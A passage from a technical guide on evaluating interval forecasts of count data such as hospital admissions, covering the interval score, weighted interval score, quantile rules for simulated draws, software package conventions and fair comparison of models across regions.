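They simulated a series whose volatility depends on its current value. If the value now is x, the next value is normally distributed with mean x/2 and standard deviation |1 + x/2|. Three methods issued 100,000 forecasts each, all with a nominal coverage of 95%:

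- The *correct* interval used the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles of the distribution of the next value, given x.
- The *fixed* interval used the long-run quantiles of the series and never changed.
- The *narrowest* interval had the smallest possible average width for 95% coverage overall.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.01% | 4.00 | 4.78 |
| Fixed | 95.08% | 5.45 | 8.05 |
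| Narrowest | 94.98% | 3.79 | 5.32 |

The average scores in the table are half those printed in Gneiting and Raftery's 2005 paper (9.55, 16.09 and 10.64 with the sign reversed), because the printed values do not fit the paper's formula. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the correct 95% interval has width 3.92σ and expected score 4.68σ, so an average width of 4.00 should give an average score of about 4.77, not 9.55. Halving all three scores does not change the ranking.

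All three methods pass a coverage check, but the one with the narrowest intervals overall covers quiet days more often than it needs to and volatile days too rarely. This saves width because volatile days need wider intervals for the same coverage. When the standard deviation is 0.5, the interval covers the next value 98% of the time. When it is 3, coverage falls to 82%. At 7.36 or above, where uncertainty is greatest, the interval is a single point. A hospital using these forecasts would have the right coverage over the year but would be unprepared for every outbreak.

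The interval score reflects this because large misses on volatile days raise the score by more than the narrower intervals reduce it. The average penalty was 1.53 for the narrowest interval and 0.78 for the correct one.

Allen and colleagues explain such differences by splitting the average score into three terms:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

*Uncertainty* is the score of the best interval that stays the same every day. The other two terms depend on a corrected forecast, which replaces each interval with the true quantiles of the outcome on days when the method issues that interval. *Discrimination* is how much better the corrected forecast scores than the unchanging interval. *Miscalibration* is how much worse the original forecast scores than the corrected one.

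In Gneiting and Raftery's simulation, the fixed interval is the best one that never changes, so its score of 8.05 is the uncertainty. The correct interval scores 4.78 and has no miscalibration, so its discrimination is 3.27. The narrowest interval is always centred on x/2, so anyone who sees it can work out x and, from that, the correct interval. Its discrimination is therefore also 3.27, but miscalibration makes its score 0.54 worse than the correct interval's. The fixed interval is reliable but uninformative, and a coverage check cannot distinguish that fault from the narrowest interval's miscalibration.

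Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true quantiles, so Allen and colleagues estimate them with isotonic distributional regression. This method assumes that outcomes tend to be higher when the ends of the forecast interval are higher. The assumption is usually reasonable for daily counts, but the estimate needs a fairly long record.

Coverage and width are still worth reporting alongside the score, as Statnett does when it compares forecasts for the power grid. They help explain a difference in scores, and a reader can understand them without knowing α.

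### Other scores for central intervals

Other scoring functions besides the pinball loss are consistent for a quantile, so other scores besides the interval score are consistent for a central interval. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) describes the general family. An analyst can apply an increasing function to both ends of the interval and to the outcome before computing the losses, and can weight the two ends differently. The best report is still the same pair of quantiles after either change.

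They then prove that two requirements leave only the interval score, apart from changes that cannot affect a comparison, such as doubling every score. One requirement is symmetry: turning the number line around, so that misses above become misses below, must not change the score. The other can take either of two forms. Adding the same number to the outcome and both ends must leave the score alone, or multiplying all three by a positive number must multiply the score by that number. (The second form also needs the score to be smooth.)

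These conditions are natural for temperatures but more debatable for counts. If adding a constant to the ends and the outcome leaves the score unchanged, a miss of 10 patients adds the same penalty above an upper end of 15 as above an upper end of 600, though it matters far more at the small hospital. An analyst who wants to penalize relative misses can take logarithms of the ends and the outcome, after adding 1 so that the logarithm is defined on days with zero admissions. This version is consistent for the same quantiles but gives more weight to quiet periods and small sites.

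Health agencies publish both new deaths and cumulative deaths. Bracher and colleagues mention a practical advantage of the ordinary interval score, which is that it is the same for both when the forecast is one period ahead, because the two then differ only by the known total so far.

### Shortest intervals

Bayesian software often reports a highest-density interval, which for a distribution with a single peak is the shortest interval that contains the required probability. For skewed counts it differs from the central interval. The negative binomial with mean 60 and size 4 has a shortest 90% interval from 13 to 106, with a width of 93 instead of 99. (Several others are equally short.)

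The interval score is the wrong measure for this interval because it penalizes a forecaster for correctly reporting something other than the central interval. A forecaster who knew the true distribution and reported 13 to 106 would have an expected score of 132 a day, 6 points worse than the 126 for the central interval.

Brehmer and Gneiting prove that if forecasters of counts may use every distribution with a single peak at some given count of 1 or more, no alternative score has an expected value that is best for the shortest intervals and no others.

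A small example shows why. Suppose a quiet ward has one of two distributions for daily admissions, and the forecaster wants a 90% interval:

| Admissions | Distribution A | Distribution B | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| 3 or more | 5% | 7% | 6% |

Under A, the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 both contain 91%, so both are shortest intervals and must have the same expected score. Under B, the interval from 1 to 2 contains only 89%, so it must have a worse expected score than the interval from 0 to 1. The expected score under the mixture is the average of the expected scores under A and B, so the interval from 1 to 2 must be worse there too. But it contains exactly 90% under the mixture, which makes it a shortest interval again, so the two intervals should have equal expected scores, and no score can meet all three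 requirements.

Brehmer and Gneiting prove a similar result for broad classes of continuous distributions. They leave open whether it holds for mixtures of normal distributions, but that is little help with counts. An analyst whose software reports highest-density intervals should instead compute the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles from the draws, which takes some care when the counts are small.

### The weighted interval score

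A single interval depends on only two points of the forecast distribution. The usual remedy is to score several intervals and the median together. The weighted interval score (WIS) does this for K intervals with tail shares α₁ to α_K and a median m:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum over intervals of (α_k/2) × IS_k] / (K + ½)

Suppose a forecast has a median of 50, a 50% interval from 43 to 57 and a 95% interval from 30 to 70. With 75 admissions, the median's absolute error is 25, the 50% interval scores 14 + 4 × 18 = 86 and the 95% interval scores 240. Then

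WIS = (0.5 × 25 + 0.25 × 86 + 0.025 × 240) / 2.5 = (12.5 + 21.5 + 6) / 2.5 = 16

With 60 admissions the WIS is 5, and with 50 it is 1.8. The 95% interval alone scores 40 on both of those days.

The weight α/2 cancels the 2/α in the interval score, so each interval contributes the sum of its two pinball losses. The 95% interval's 240 would dominate the total without the weights. The weights also keep the WIS on the scale of the counts. Once the outcome is outside every interval, each further patient adds 1 to both the WIS and the absolute error. The WIS is the absolute error of the median when there are no intervals.

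The WIS also equals the average of twice the pinball loss over all the quantiles in the forecast, because each interval's weighted score is the sum of the pinball losses at its two endpoints, and the median's absolute error is twice its pinball loss. In the example, the five doubled losses are 2.25, 16, 25, 27 and 9.75, which again average 16.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the same average taken over every level between 0 and 1. With many evenly spaced quantiles, the WIS approximates it closely. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's median and eleven intervals provide 23 quantiles, spaced slightly closer together in the tails. Bracher and colleagues found that the WIS from those 23 levels agreed almost perfectly with the CRPS for 26 influenza models.

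The WIS splits into width, overprediction and underprediction, as the interval score does. In the KCDE and SARIMA comparison, the average WIS was 0.25 percentage points of influenza-like illness for KCDE and 0.35 for SARIMA. Most of the difference again came from misses.

The weighted interval score (WIS) penalizes a forecast less than some alternatives do when the forecast gives too little probability to extreme days. Bracher and colleagues compare two negative binomial forecasts, one with mean 60 and size 4 and the other with mean 80 and size 10, on a day when the count is 190. The second has the better (lower) WIS, 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles are closer to 190. The first has the better logarithmic score (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the observed count), 9.37 against 9.69, because its heavier tail gives 190 a higher probability. The WIS is more useful for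 someone deciding how many beds to prepare, because the second forecast's 0.95 quantile was 128 beds and the first's was 118. The logarithmic score suits a user for whom badly misjudging a single extreme would have serious consequences.

Two of the 26 influenza models had accurate centres but tails that were much too thin. They did fairly well on the WIS and exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score. The WIS and the CRPS agreed almost exactly, and neither could have replaced examining the two models' tails.

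An analyst who has all the draws can compute the CRPS directly from them. The WIS is for forecasts given as a list of quantiles, the format most forecasting hubs and competitions use.

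## Finding the interval from simulated whole numbers

A model that delivers draws does not deliver the two quantiles that the interval score needs, so the analyst has to estimate them, one day at a time:

1. Sort the day's draws from smallest to largest.
2. Find the α/2 quantile, l, and the 1 − α/2 quantile, u, of the sorted list.
3. Put l, u and the observed count into the formula for the interval score.
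4. Average the scores over the days.

Step 2 involves a choice, because more than one number can serve as the same quantile. The ends of an 80% interval are the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. The ten draws for day 23 of the simulated outbreak, in order, are 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 9. Nine of them are at or below 6, so 6 is a reasonable 0.9 quantile. The same nine are also at or below 7 and 8, so either of those would be reasonable too.

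Doss, Flegal and colleagues (2012), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles*, find the position in the sorted list by multiplying the number of draws by the quantile level and rounding up to a whole number. Here 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the upper end is the ninth draw, 6. This rule is type 1 in R's `quantile` function. The function's default, type 7, interpolates between draws. For n draws and level p, it uses position 1 + (n − 1)p, which is 9.1 here, so the upper end is a tenth of the way from the ninth draw, 6, to the tenth, 9, which is 6.3. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) rounds n × p down and adds 1, which gives the tenth draw, 9.

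| Rule | 80% interval | Score if the count is 2 | Score if the count is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round up (type 1) | 2 to 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Interpolate (type 7) | 2 to 6.3 | 4.3 | 21.3 |
| Round down, add 1 | 2 to 9 | 7 | 7 |

The actual count was 2, so the scores for the same ten draws range from 4 to 7, depending on the rule. With thousands of draws, neighbouring values in the sorted list usually differ by 0 or 1, and the choice of rule hardly matters. It still makes sense to use the same rule for every model and to name it.

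Type 1 is a good choice for counts because it always returns a count that the model simulated. Interpolated ends are acceptable, but they cannot improve on whole numbers. No count can fall between 6 and 7, so the expected score changes linearly as the upper end moves from 6 to 7, and the better of those two whole numbers scores at least as well as any fraction between them.

In R, if `draws` is a matrix with one row per draw and one column per day, `apply(draws, 2, quantile, probs = alpha/2, type = 1)` gives the lower ends of the intervals, and the same call with `probs = 1 - alpha/2` gives the upper ends. In Python, NumPy's `quantile` function also interpolates by default, but `method="inverted_cdf"` applies the type 1 rule.

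### What the packages compute

The `ints_sample` function in the R package scoringRules calculates the interval score for each day but does not average the scores. According to its documentation page, *Quantile and interval scores*, the user supplies the observed counts, the draws and a target coverage such as 0.8. The function calculates the two quantile levels, estimates the quantiles with type 7 unless the user chooses another rule, adds the two pinball losses and multiplies the sum by 2/α. For the ten draws and a count of 2, it returns 4.3, or 4 with `type = 1`. It expects one row per day, so an analyst whose matrix has one column per day must transpose it first.

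Other packages take the level in a different form, and some rescale the result. The tests that come with scoringRules (2024) include a case that is easy to try in any package, with an 80% interval from −1 to 1 and an outcome of 2. The width is 2, the outcome is 1 above the interval, and 2/α is 10, so the score should be 2 + 10 × 1 = 12.

| Function | Setting for an 80% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
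| `ints_quantiles` in scoringRules (R) | `target_coverage = 0.8` | 12 |
| `interval_score` in scoringutils (R) | `interval_range = 80` | 1.2 |
| `interval_score` in scoringrules (Python) | `alpha = 0.2` | 12 |

The scoringutils result is smaller because the function multiplies the score by α/2 unless the user sets `weigh = FALSE`. The formula at the top of its documentation page, *interval_score*, omits this factor, which is mentioned only in the list of arguments. The factor makes sense for a package built around the weighted interval score, which uses the same weights. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), a paper on financial portfolios, also uses the smaller version, defined as the sum of the two pinball losses. A constant factor does not change which model scores best at a single coverage level, but it makes scores from different papers look very different.

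The Python page, also called *interval_score*, describes the argument `alpha` as "The 1 - alpha level for the PI", which a reader could take to mean the coverage. Entering the coverage, 0.8, would give 4.5 in the test case instead of 12. The examples with a printed score don't clarify the meaning, because they use 0.5, where α and the coverage are equal, and their outcomes all lie inside the intervals. An older page for the same package, *interval_score*, gives the default weights in the weighted interval score as 2/α instead of α/2. In the earlier example with 75 admissions, those weights would raise the score from 16 to 3,983.

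*Quantile Interval Score and Interval Score*, in the scores documentation, describes a separate Python function for intervals that are not central, such as one with quantile levels 0.2 and 0.9. The ordinary interval score would be wrong for that pair because it rewards a forecaster for reporting equal tail probabilities.

According to the scoringutils change log, `interval_score` is now an internal function, and the recommended replacement is `wis`, which computes the weighted interval score. The release after version 2.2.0 fixed a fault in the step that turns draws into quantiles. If a user asked for levels that were not symmetric around 0.5, such as 0.1 and 0.2, the package could return the wrong quantiles without a warning. Requests for both ends of a central interval were unaffected because those levels are symmetric. The same release fixed a function for the squared error of the mean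 that gave wrong results for a single observation. Working through one small case by hand takes a minute and would catch most of these problems.

### The cost of too few draws

Estimated quantiles vary from one simulation run to the next. Suppose the true quantile at level p is q. Each independent draw has probability p of falling at or below q, so the share of n draws that do so has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). To turn this error in probability into an error in patients, we divide by the density f(q), the rate at which probability accumulates near q:

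standard error of the quantile = √(p(1 − p)/n) / f(q)

For counts, the probability of the count q replaces the density. The negative binomial with mean 60 and size 4 has a 90% interval from 19 to 118 admissions. The probability of exactly 19 admissions is 0.69%, and that of exactly 118 is 0.22%. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is therefore 1.0 admissions at the lower end and 3.2 at the upper end.

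*Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* shows how to express this uncertainty without estimating a density. The number of draws at or below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution. For 1,000 draws and the 0.95 quantile, the binomial has mean 950 and standard deviation 6.9, so the true quantile will lie between the 937th and 964th smallest draws about 95% of the time. In the example, those draws will typically be near 113 and 126.

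These errors raise the expected score. At the true quantile, the expected score is flat, because widening the interval slightly costs as much as it saves. Away from that point the slope changes at a rate of (2/α) × f(q), so an end that is off by e adds about

½ × (2/α) × f(q) × e² = f(q) × e²/α

The average value of e² is the squared standard error, p(1 − p)/(n f(q)²). At the upper end p is 1 − α/2, and at both ends p(1 − p) equals (α/2)(1 − α/2). Substituting this gives the average cost of estimating one end:

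(1 − α/2) / (2n f(q))

For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ and a 95% interval, f(q) is 0.0584/σ, so the two ends together cost 16.7σ/n. With the exact quantiles, the expected score would be 4.68σ. The increase is therefore about 357/n per cent, or 3.6% with 100 draws and 0.4% with 1,000. The same calculation at other levels gives:

| Coverage | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
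|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 0.22% | 0.02% |
| 95% | 3.6% | 0.36% | 0.04% |
| 98% | 7.0% | 0.70% | 0.07% |

The figure for a 98% interval with 100 draws is crude, because only about one draw falls beyond each end. For the 90% interval in the negative binomial example, using 100 draws adds 2.9 points to an expected score of 126. About three quarters of that increase comes from the upper end, because large counts are spread thinly.

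Scoring more days does not remove this increase in the expected score, because it applies to every day. If one team submits 100 draws a day and another submits 10,000, the first team's expected score is a few per cent worse for that reason alone, and this gap may be as large as the real difference between the models. RMSE is much less sensitive to the number of draws. With 100 draws, a correct forecast's expected squared error rises by 1% and its RMSE by about 0.5%.

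Intervals computed from few draws also tend to be too narrow. For a continuous distribution, the expected probability between the i-th and j-th of n sorted independent draws is (j − i)/(n + 1). With ten draws, the type 1 rule uses the first and ninth for an 80% interval, which would contain 8/11, or 73%, of the probability on average. With 100 draws, a nominal 95% interval contains 94.1% on average under type 1 and about 93% under type 7. With 1,000 draws, both are within 0.2 percentage points of 95%.

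The problem is worst in the tails. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2025) took repeated samples of 10, 15, 25 and 50 values from large sets of machine-learning results and compared the sample quantiles with those of the full sets. Relative bias was smallest for the middle quantiles and larger towards both extremes. In *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) also warn that precision is lost in the tails, and say this is one reason forecasters often publish quantiles instead of draws. Publishing quantiles only helps if the forecasters compute them from many draws. An evaluator who receives 100 of 10,000 draws cannot estimate the tails as precisely as a forecaster who uses them all.

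### Draws from a Markov chain

The formulas above assume n independent draws. In a Markov chain, neighbouring draws are similar, so 1,000 of them usually carry less information than 1,000 independent ones. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same precision, and it replaces n in the formulas.

The standard error of an estimated quantile depends on how long the chain stays on one side of the quantile. Doss and colleagues replace p(1 − p) in the standard error with a larger quantity that includes the covariance between whether a draw is at or below the quantile and whether each later draw is. To estimate this quantity, they cut the chain into long batches, compute the share of draws in each batch that are at or below the estimated quantile, and multiply the variance of these shares by the batch length.

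They also tested how long a chain has to be in a simple case where the true median was 0. The estimated median was off by more than 0.1 in 60 of 500 runs with 500 steps each, in 9 of 500 runs with 1,000 steps, and in none with 4,700 steps. Their theory is for continuous distributions, so for counts it is safer to report the uncertainty as a range of sorted draws, with the effective sample size in place of n.

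Dependence between draws in the chain affects predicted counts less than it affects parameters. In the earlier example, the rate has mean 60 and variance 15, and the count has variance 75. If successive rates have a correlation of 0.9, successive counts have a correlation of 0.9 × 15/75 = 0.18, because each count adds independent Poisson variation. If the correlation also decays geometrically, 1,000 draws estimate the average rate as precisely as about 50 independent draws would, and the average count as precisely as about 220. For the upper end of a 90% interval for the count, the equivalent is roughly 500, by a normal approximation. A low effective sample size for a parameter therefore does not necessarily mean that the forecast interval is imprecise.

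### Fair scores

Weather forecasters have studied the small-sample problem closely, because each draw from a weather model takes a lot of computing and they may have only 10 to 50 draws. They address the problem with fair scores, which adjust for the number of draws. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) defines a score as fair if its average over both the random draws and the outcome is best when the forecaster draws from the true distribution.

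The usual CRPS calculation subtracts half the average distance between pairs of draws. It includes each draw paired with itself, at a distance of zero, which makes the subtracted term too small. The fair version of the CRPS leaves these pairs out. For day 23, the average distance between the draws and the outcome is 2.4. The subtracted term is 1.08 in the usual version and 1.20 in the fair one, so the CRPS falls from 1.32 to 1.20. With 1,000 draws from the same forecast, the difference would be about 0.001.

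*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) describes how the correction can go wrong. If all draws but one equal the outcome, the remaining draw has no effect on the fair CRPS. This matters for small counts, where exact matches are common. On a day with no admissions, a forecast of nine zeros and one 500 has a fair CRPS of exactly 0, the best possible. To avoid this, the paper uses a weighted average of the usual and fair versions.

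Some methods for correcting weather forecasts adjust each draw using the average of all the draws, so the draws are no longer independent. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, shows that tuning such a method to the fair CRPS can improve the score while making the forecasts too spread out, even when they were reliable to begin with.

These results do not give a fair interval score. The correction to the CRPS works because pairs of draws give an unbiased estimate of the average distance between two draws. No method that uses a fixed number of draws can estimate a quantile without bias for every distribution. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) reports fair versions of the CRPS, the Brier score and the RMSE of the average forecast, all of which use only averages over draws or pairs of draws.

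For Bayesian count models this is a small loss. Krüger and colleagues point out that fair scores are less useful for Markov chain output, because there are already thousands of draws, more take little computation, and the corrections require independent draws, which these are not. Someone who has only 20 draws for each day and can't produce more would do better to report the fair CRPS than a 95% interval score.

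### Averaging distributions instead of counts

The usual method draws one count from the model's distribution at each parameter value in the chain. It is often better to keep the whole distribution at each of those values and average the distributions. Krüger and colleagues call this the mixture-of-parameters estimator.

Suppose a Poisson model for a quiet ward has produced just three draws of the rate: 1, 2 and 3 admissions a day. The probability of k admissions or fewer is:

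| k | Rate 1 | Rate 2 | Rate 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.184 |
| 1 | 0.736 | 0.406 | 0.199 | 0.447 |
| 2 | 0.920 | 0.677 | 0.423 | 0.673 |
| 3 | 0.981 | 0.857 | 0.647 | 0.828 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.947 | 0.815 | 0.920 |

The quantile at each level is the smallest k whose average cumulative probability reaches that level. The 0.1 quantile is 0 and the 0.9 quantile is 4, so the 80% interval is 0 to 4. In R, `mean(ppois(k, lambda))` gives the last column, where `lambda` holds the draws of the rate. For a negative binomial model, `pnbinom` replaces `ppois`.

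The forecaster should average the probabilities, not the quantiles. The three distributions have 0.9 quantiles of 2, 4 and 5, which average 3.7. Averaging quantiles loses part of the uncertainty about the rate, and the loss grows as the rates move further apart.

Krüger and colleagues tested the method on simulated chains for which they knew the exact forecast distribution. They compared it with three methods that use one simulated outcome per parameter draw: taking the outcomes as they are, smoothing them into a density, and fitting a normal distribution. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and measured how much worse the expected score was than with the exact distribution. Averaging the distributions over 150 parameter draws typically did better on the CRPS than smoothing 20,000 simulated outcomes, and 50 draws were enough to do better on the logarithmic score. The normal approximation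 never converged to the exact distribution, however long the chain was.

They then made 74 forecasts of quarterly growth in US gross domestic product from 1996 to 2014, with 16 separate chains. The scores from the averaged distributions varied least from chain to chain at every sample size, so an analyst who uses these distributions and reruns the model with a new random seed gets nearly the same score.

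Their experiments used continuous outcomes and did not score single intervals, but they note that the method works with Poisson and negative binomial models. The gain for an interval depends on how much of the uncertainty comes from the parameters. In the example where the rate has mean 60 and variance 15, a normal approximation suggests that, with independent parameter draws, about 17 times as many simulated counts would be needed to estimate the upper end of a 90% interval equally well. If successive rates have a correlation of 0.9, only about twice as many would be needed, because uncertainty about the rates then dominates and affects both methods.

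The method needs a formula for the count's distribution at fixed parameter values. Most regression models for counts provide this formula for each day's count. There may be no such formula for a weekly total, especially if each day's count depends on the previous day's, and simulating counts is then simpler.

### The effect of using expected counts

To average distributions, an analyst starts from draws of the rate. If the analyst mistakes those draws for counts, the interval score shows how much worse the resulting interval is.

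Suppose a Poisson model has a posterior for the rate with mean 50 and standard deviation 2. The variance of the count is 50 + 4 = 54, so its standard deviation is 7.35. If the model is right, a normal approximation gives these results for a 95% interval:

| | Draws of the count | Draws of the expected count |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the draws | 7.35 | 2 |
| Width | 28.8 | 7.8 |
| Coverage | 95% | 41% |
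| Expected penalty | 5.6 | 110.3 |
| Expected score | 34.4 | 118.1 |
| RMSE | 7.35 | 7.35 |

The interval built from expected counts runs from about 46 to 54. The actual count exceeds the upper end by an average of 1.38 patients a day, counting days with no excess as zero. Each patient above the upper end adds 40 points to the score, so the penalty on that side averages 55 points, and the penalty on the other side averages the same. Compared with the interval from simulated whole numbers, this interval scores 21 points less for width but 105 points more for penalties.

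With more data, the correct interval's expected score falls towards 33, while the mistaken interval's rises towards 226. If an analyst compared two models using counts for one interval and expected counts for the other, the difference in scores would mostly reflect which software function each team had called rather than how good the models were.

The mistake usually shows in the draws before any scoring. Simulated counts are whole numbers, while expected counts almost always have decimals. For a Poisson or negative binomial model, the variance of a day's draws should also be at least as large as their mean, apart from simulation noise. The draws here have a mean of 50 and a variance of 4, so they can't be simulated counts from either model.

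### When several intervals are correct

Even with unlimited draws, whole numbers can leave the interval undetermined. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example in which the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. For an 80% interval, the lower end should be the 0.1 quantile. The probability of 0 is exactly 0.1, so both 0 and 1 qualify. By the same reasoning, both 2 and 3 qualify as the upper end. That makes four correct intervals:

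| Interval | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 to 3 | 1.0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Each miss in this example is by 1 and incurs a penalty of 2/0.2 = 10. Extending the interval by one count adds 1 to the width and removes a penalty of 10 that would occur with probability 0.1, so the expected score stays the same.

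When the interval comes from simulated draws, the choice among correct intervals is random. If slightly more than 10% of the draws are 0, the type 1 rule gives a lower end of 0, and if slightly fewer are, it gives 1. Two runs of the same model can therefore produce quite different intervals, with coverage anywhere from 80% to 100%, that have the same expected score. An organiser might ask forecasters to report the shortest correct interval, but Brehmer and Gneiting note that no consistent score can reward them for doing so.

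Exact ties like this are rare, but coverage above the nominal level is common. Each end is a quantile, so at most α/2 of the probability lies beyond it, and with whole numbers it is often much less. A Poisson count with mean 0.6 shows how large the excess can be:

| 90% interval | Coverage | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 87.8% | 3.98 |
| 0 to 2 | 97.7% | 2.54 |

No interval of whole numbers starting at 0 has coverage of exactly 90%. The central 90% interval is 0 to 2, because at least 95% of the probability must be at or below the upper end, and only 87.8% is at or below 1. Choosing between 0 to 1 and 0 to 2 by which has coverage closer to 90% would give 0 to 1, which has a much worse interval score.

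The excess coverage shrinks as counts grow. At each end of the interval, it is no larger than the probability of the endpoint value. For the interval from 19 to 118, those probabilities are 0.69% and 0.22%, so the coverage exceeds 90% by at most 0.9 percentage points.

Brehmer and Gneiting warn that, because of this, a test of whether coverage equals the nominal level will reject a perfect forecast of counts if given enough data. Testing whether coverage is at least the nominal level avoids the problem but cannot detect intervals that are too wide. Comparing forecasts by the interval score remains valid.

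A better benchmark is the coverage that the model implies. For each day, the analyst can compute the share of draws from l to u inclusive, and then average these shares over the days. If the average is 97.7% and the nominal 90% interval contains 97% of the outcomes, the excess over 90% needs no further explanation. If the average is only 91% and the interval contains 97%, the forecasts are probably too wide.

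### Checking the result

The standard interval score is the width plus a nonnegative penalty, so the average score can never be smaller than the average width over the same days. If a table lists an average width of 29 and an average score of 0.9 for a model's 95% intervals, the score cannot be on the standard scale. The software most likely multiplied it by α/2, which is 0.025 for a 95% interval. Dividing 0.9 by 0.025 would then give 36, a plausible score for intervals of that width.

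Reporting coverage beside the score makes a sharper check possible. When the ends are whole numbers, every miss is by at least one count, so

average score ≥ average width + (2/α) × share of outcomes outside the interval

If 95% intervals have an average width of 29 and contain 90% of the outcomes, the average score must be at least 29 + 40 × 0.1 = 33. A reported score of 31 would mean that at least one of the three numbers is wrong or that they come from different sets of days.

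## Averaging scores and comparing models over many days

Average scores from different sets of days cannot show which of two models is better. A model with no forecasts for the worst fortnight of an outbreak may have a better average than a model that forecast every day well. A fair comparison takes four steps:

1. Pick a series of past dates. On each date, fit every model to the data available at the time and forecast the days that follow.
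2. Keep only the days, regions and horizons (numbers of days ahead) for which every model has a forecast.
3. Score each forecast separately and store the scores in a table, with one row per forecast and one column per model.
4. Average each column.

Interval scores can go into the table as they are, because the average of a proper score is still proper, as Bracher and colleagues point out. For RMSE, the table should hold squared errors, and the analyst takes the root once, after averaging. Suppose two models forecast admissions in a small region and a large one over the same days:

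| | RMSE, small region | RMSE, large region | Average of the two RMSEs | RMSE over both regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 50 | 27.5 | 35.5 |
| Model B | 10 | 47 | 28.5 | 34.0 |

Model A's overall RMSE is the square root of the average of 25 and 2,500. Model B has the better overall RMSE, but model A has the better average of regional RMSEs, because taking square roots before averaging reduces the large region's influence. If each region had only one day of data, the average of regional RMSEs would be the mean absolute error, for which the best forecast to report is the median. With many days per region this distortion is small, but a paper should still state which of the two it reports.

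### Busy days and large regions

The large region supplies 99% of model A's mean squared error, so the small region hardly affects the overall RMSE. The interval score has the same problem in a milder form, because it grows in proportion to the counts and not to their square. For correct forecasts in two regions with means of 60 and 600, the larger region's share of the total expected score would be:

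| Counts in both regions | Squared error | 90% interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial, size 4 | 99% | 91% |
| Poisson | 91% | 76% |

Busy days outweigh quiet days in a region's average in the same way, so one city or one wave of infection can determine the result of a comparison that covers a whole country for a year.

Bracher and colleagues consider this emphasis reasonable, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. That is right for someone who allocates supplies across a country, but an average that mostly reflects the capital is of little use to a small hospital.

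The simplest remedy is to report each region separately. Bracher and colleagues also suggest separate averages for each horizon, because scores at long horizons vary more and can dominate the total. But with 50 regions and 14 horizons, this gives 700 averages for each model, and almost any model will look good in some of them.

Another remedy is to divide a model's average score by that of a simple baseline, such as the count on the same weekday last week. A ratio of 0.8 means the model's score is 20% better. The analyst should divide one average by the other rather than average the daily ratios, because a daily ratio of squared errors is undefined when the baseline is exactly right and its error is zero. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, note that such ratios are not strictly proper, but that forecasters widely use them and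 consider them largely unproblematic.

Ratios also help when some forecasts are missing. For each pair of models, Bosse and colleagues divide one model's score by the other's, using only the forecasts that both models made. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios, in which a ratio of 2 and a ratio of ½ cancel out. This uses more data than step 2, which discards a day if any model lacks a forecast for it.

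Hyndman and Koehler proposed scaled errors in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006). They divide each series' errors by the typical size of its past changes, which makes errors on large and small series more comparable. The divisor is known before the forecast, so scaling changes only the units and not which report is best for that series.

Dividing each error by the count that later occurs changes which forecast scores best. If 50 and 100 admissions are equally likely, the mean is 75, but the forecast that minimises the expected squared percentage error is 60, because the same error counts for more when the outcome is low. Percentage errors are also undefined on days with a count of zero. Scaled errors can fail too, though less often. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) describes products whose only sales were on the last few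 days of the record, with the same number sold each day. Their past changes were all zero, so the divisor was zero. Scaling also doesn't reduce the influence of busy days within a series, since every day has the same divisor.

### Scoring logarithms

Scoring on a log scale reduces the influence of both large regions and busy days. The analyst replaces every draw and observed count y with log(y + 1), then computes the scores as usual.

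The ends of an interval carry over directly because logarithms preserve order. If 5% of the draws are below 19, then 5% of their logarithms are below the logarithm of 19. Brehmer and Gneiting count this among the advantages of central intervals. With natural logarithms of y + 1, the 90% interval from 19 to 118 becomes 3.00 to 4.78, but the score penalises misses differently:

| Admissions | Interval score on counts | Interval score on logarithms |
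|---|---|---|
| 5 | 379 | 25.9 |
| 60 | 99 | 1.8 |
| 190 | 1,539 | 11.2 |

The score for the day with 190 admissions is four times as bad as the score for the day with 5 when computed on counts, but less than half as bad when computed on logarithms.

Averaging log(y + 1) and converting the result back to admissions gives a number below the mean. If 9 and 99 admissions are equally likely, the mean is 54, but the average of log(y + 1) converts back to only 30.6. For the negative binomial with mean 60 and size 4, it converts back to about 52, which is below even the median of 55. RMSE on logarithms therefore rewards a lower forecast than ordinary RMSE does. It no longer checks the expected number of patients, and a model whose means are correct will seem to predict too many admissions. The forecast used in this score should be the average of the logarithms of the draws, not the logarithm of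 their average.

Bosse and colleagues make three arguments for scoring epidemic forecasts on the log scale. The first is that an error on the log scale is close to a relative error, which many readers find easier to interpret.

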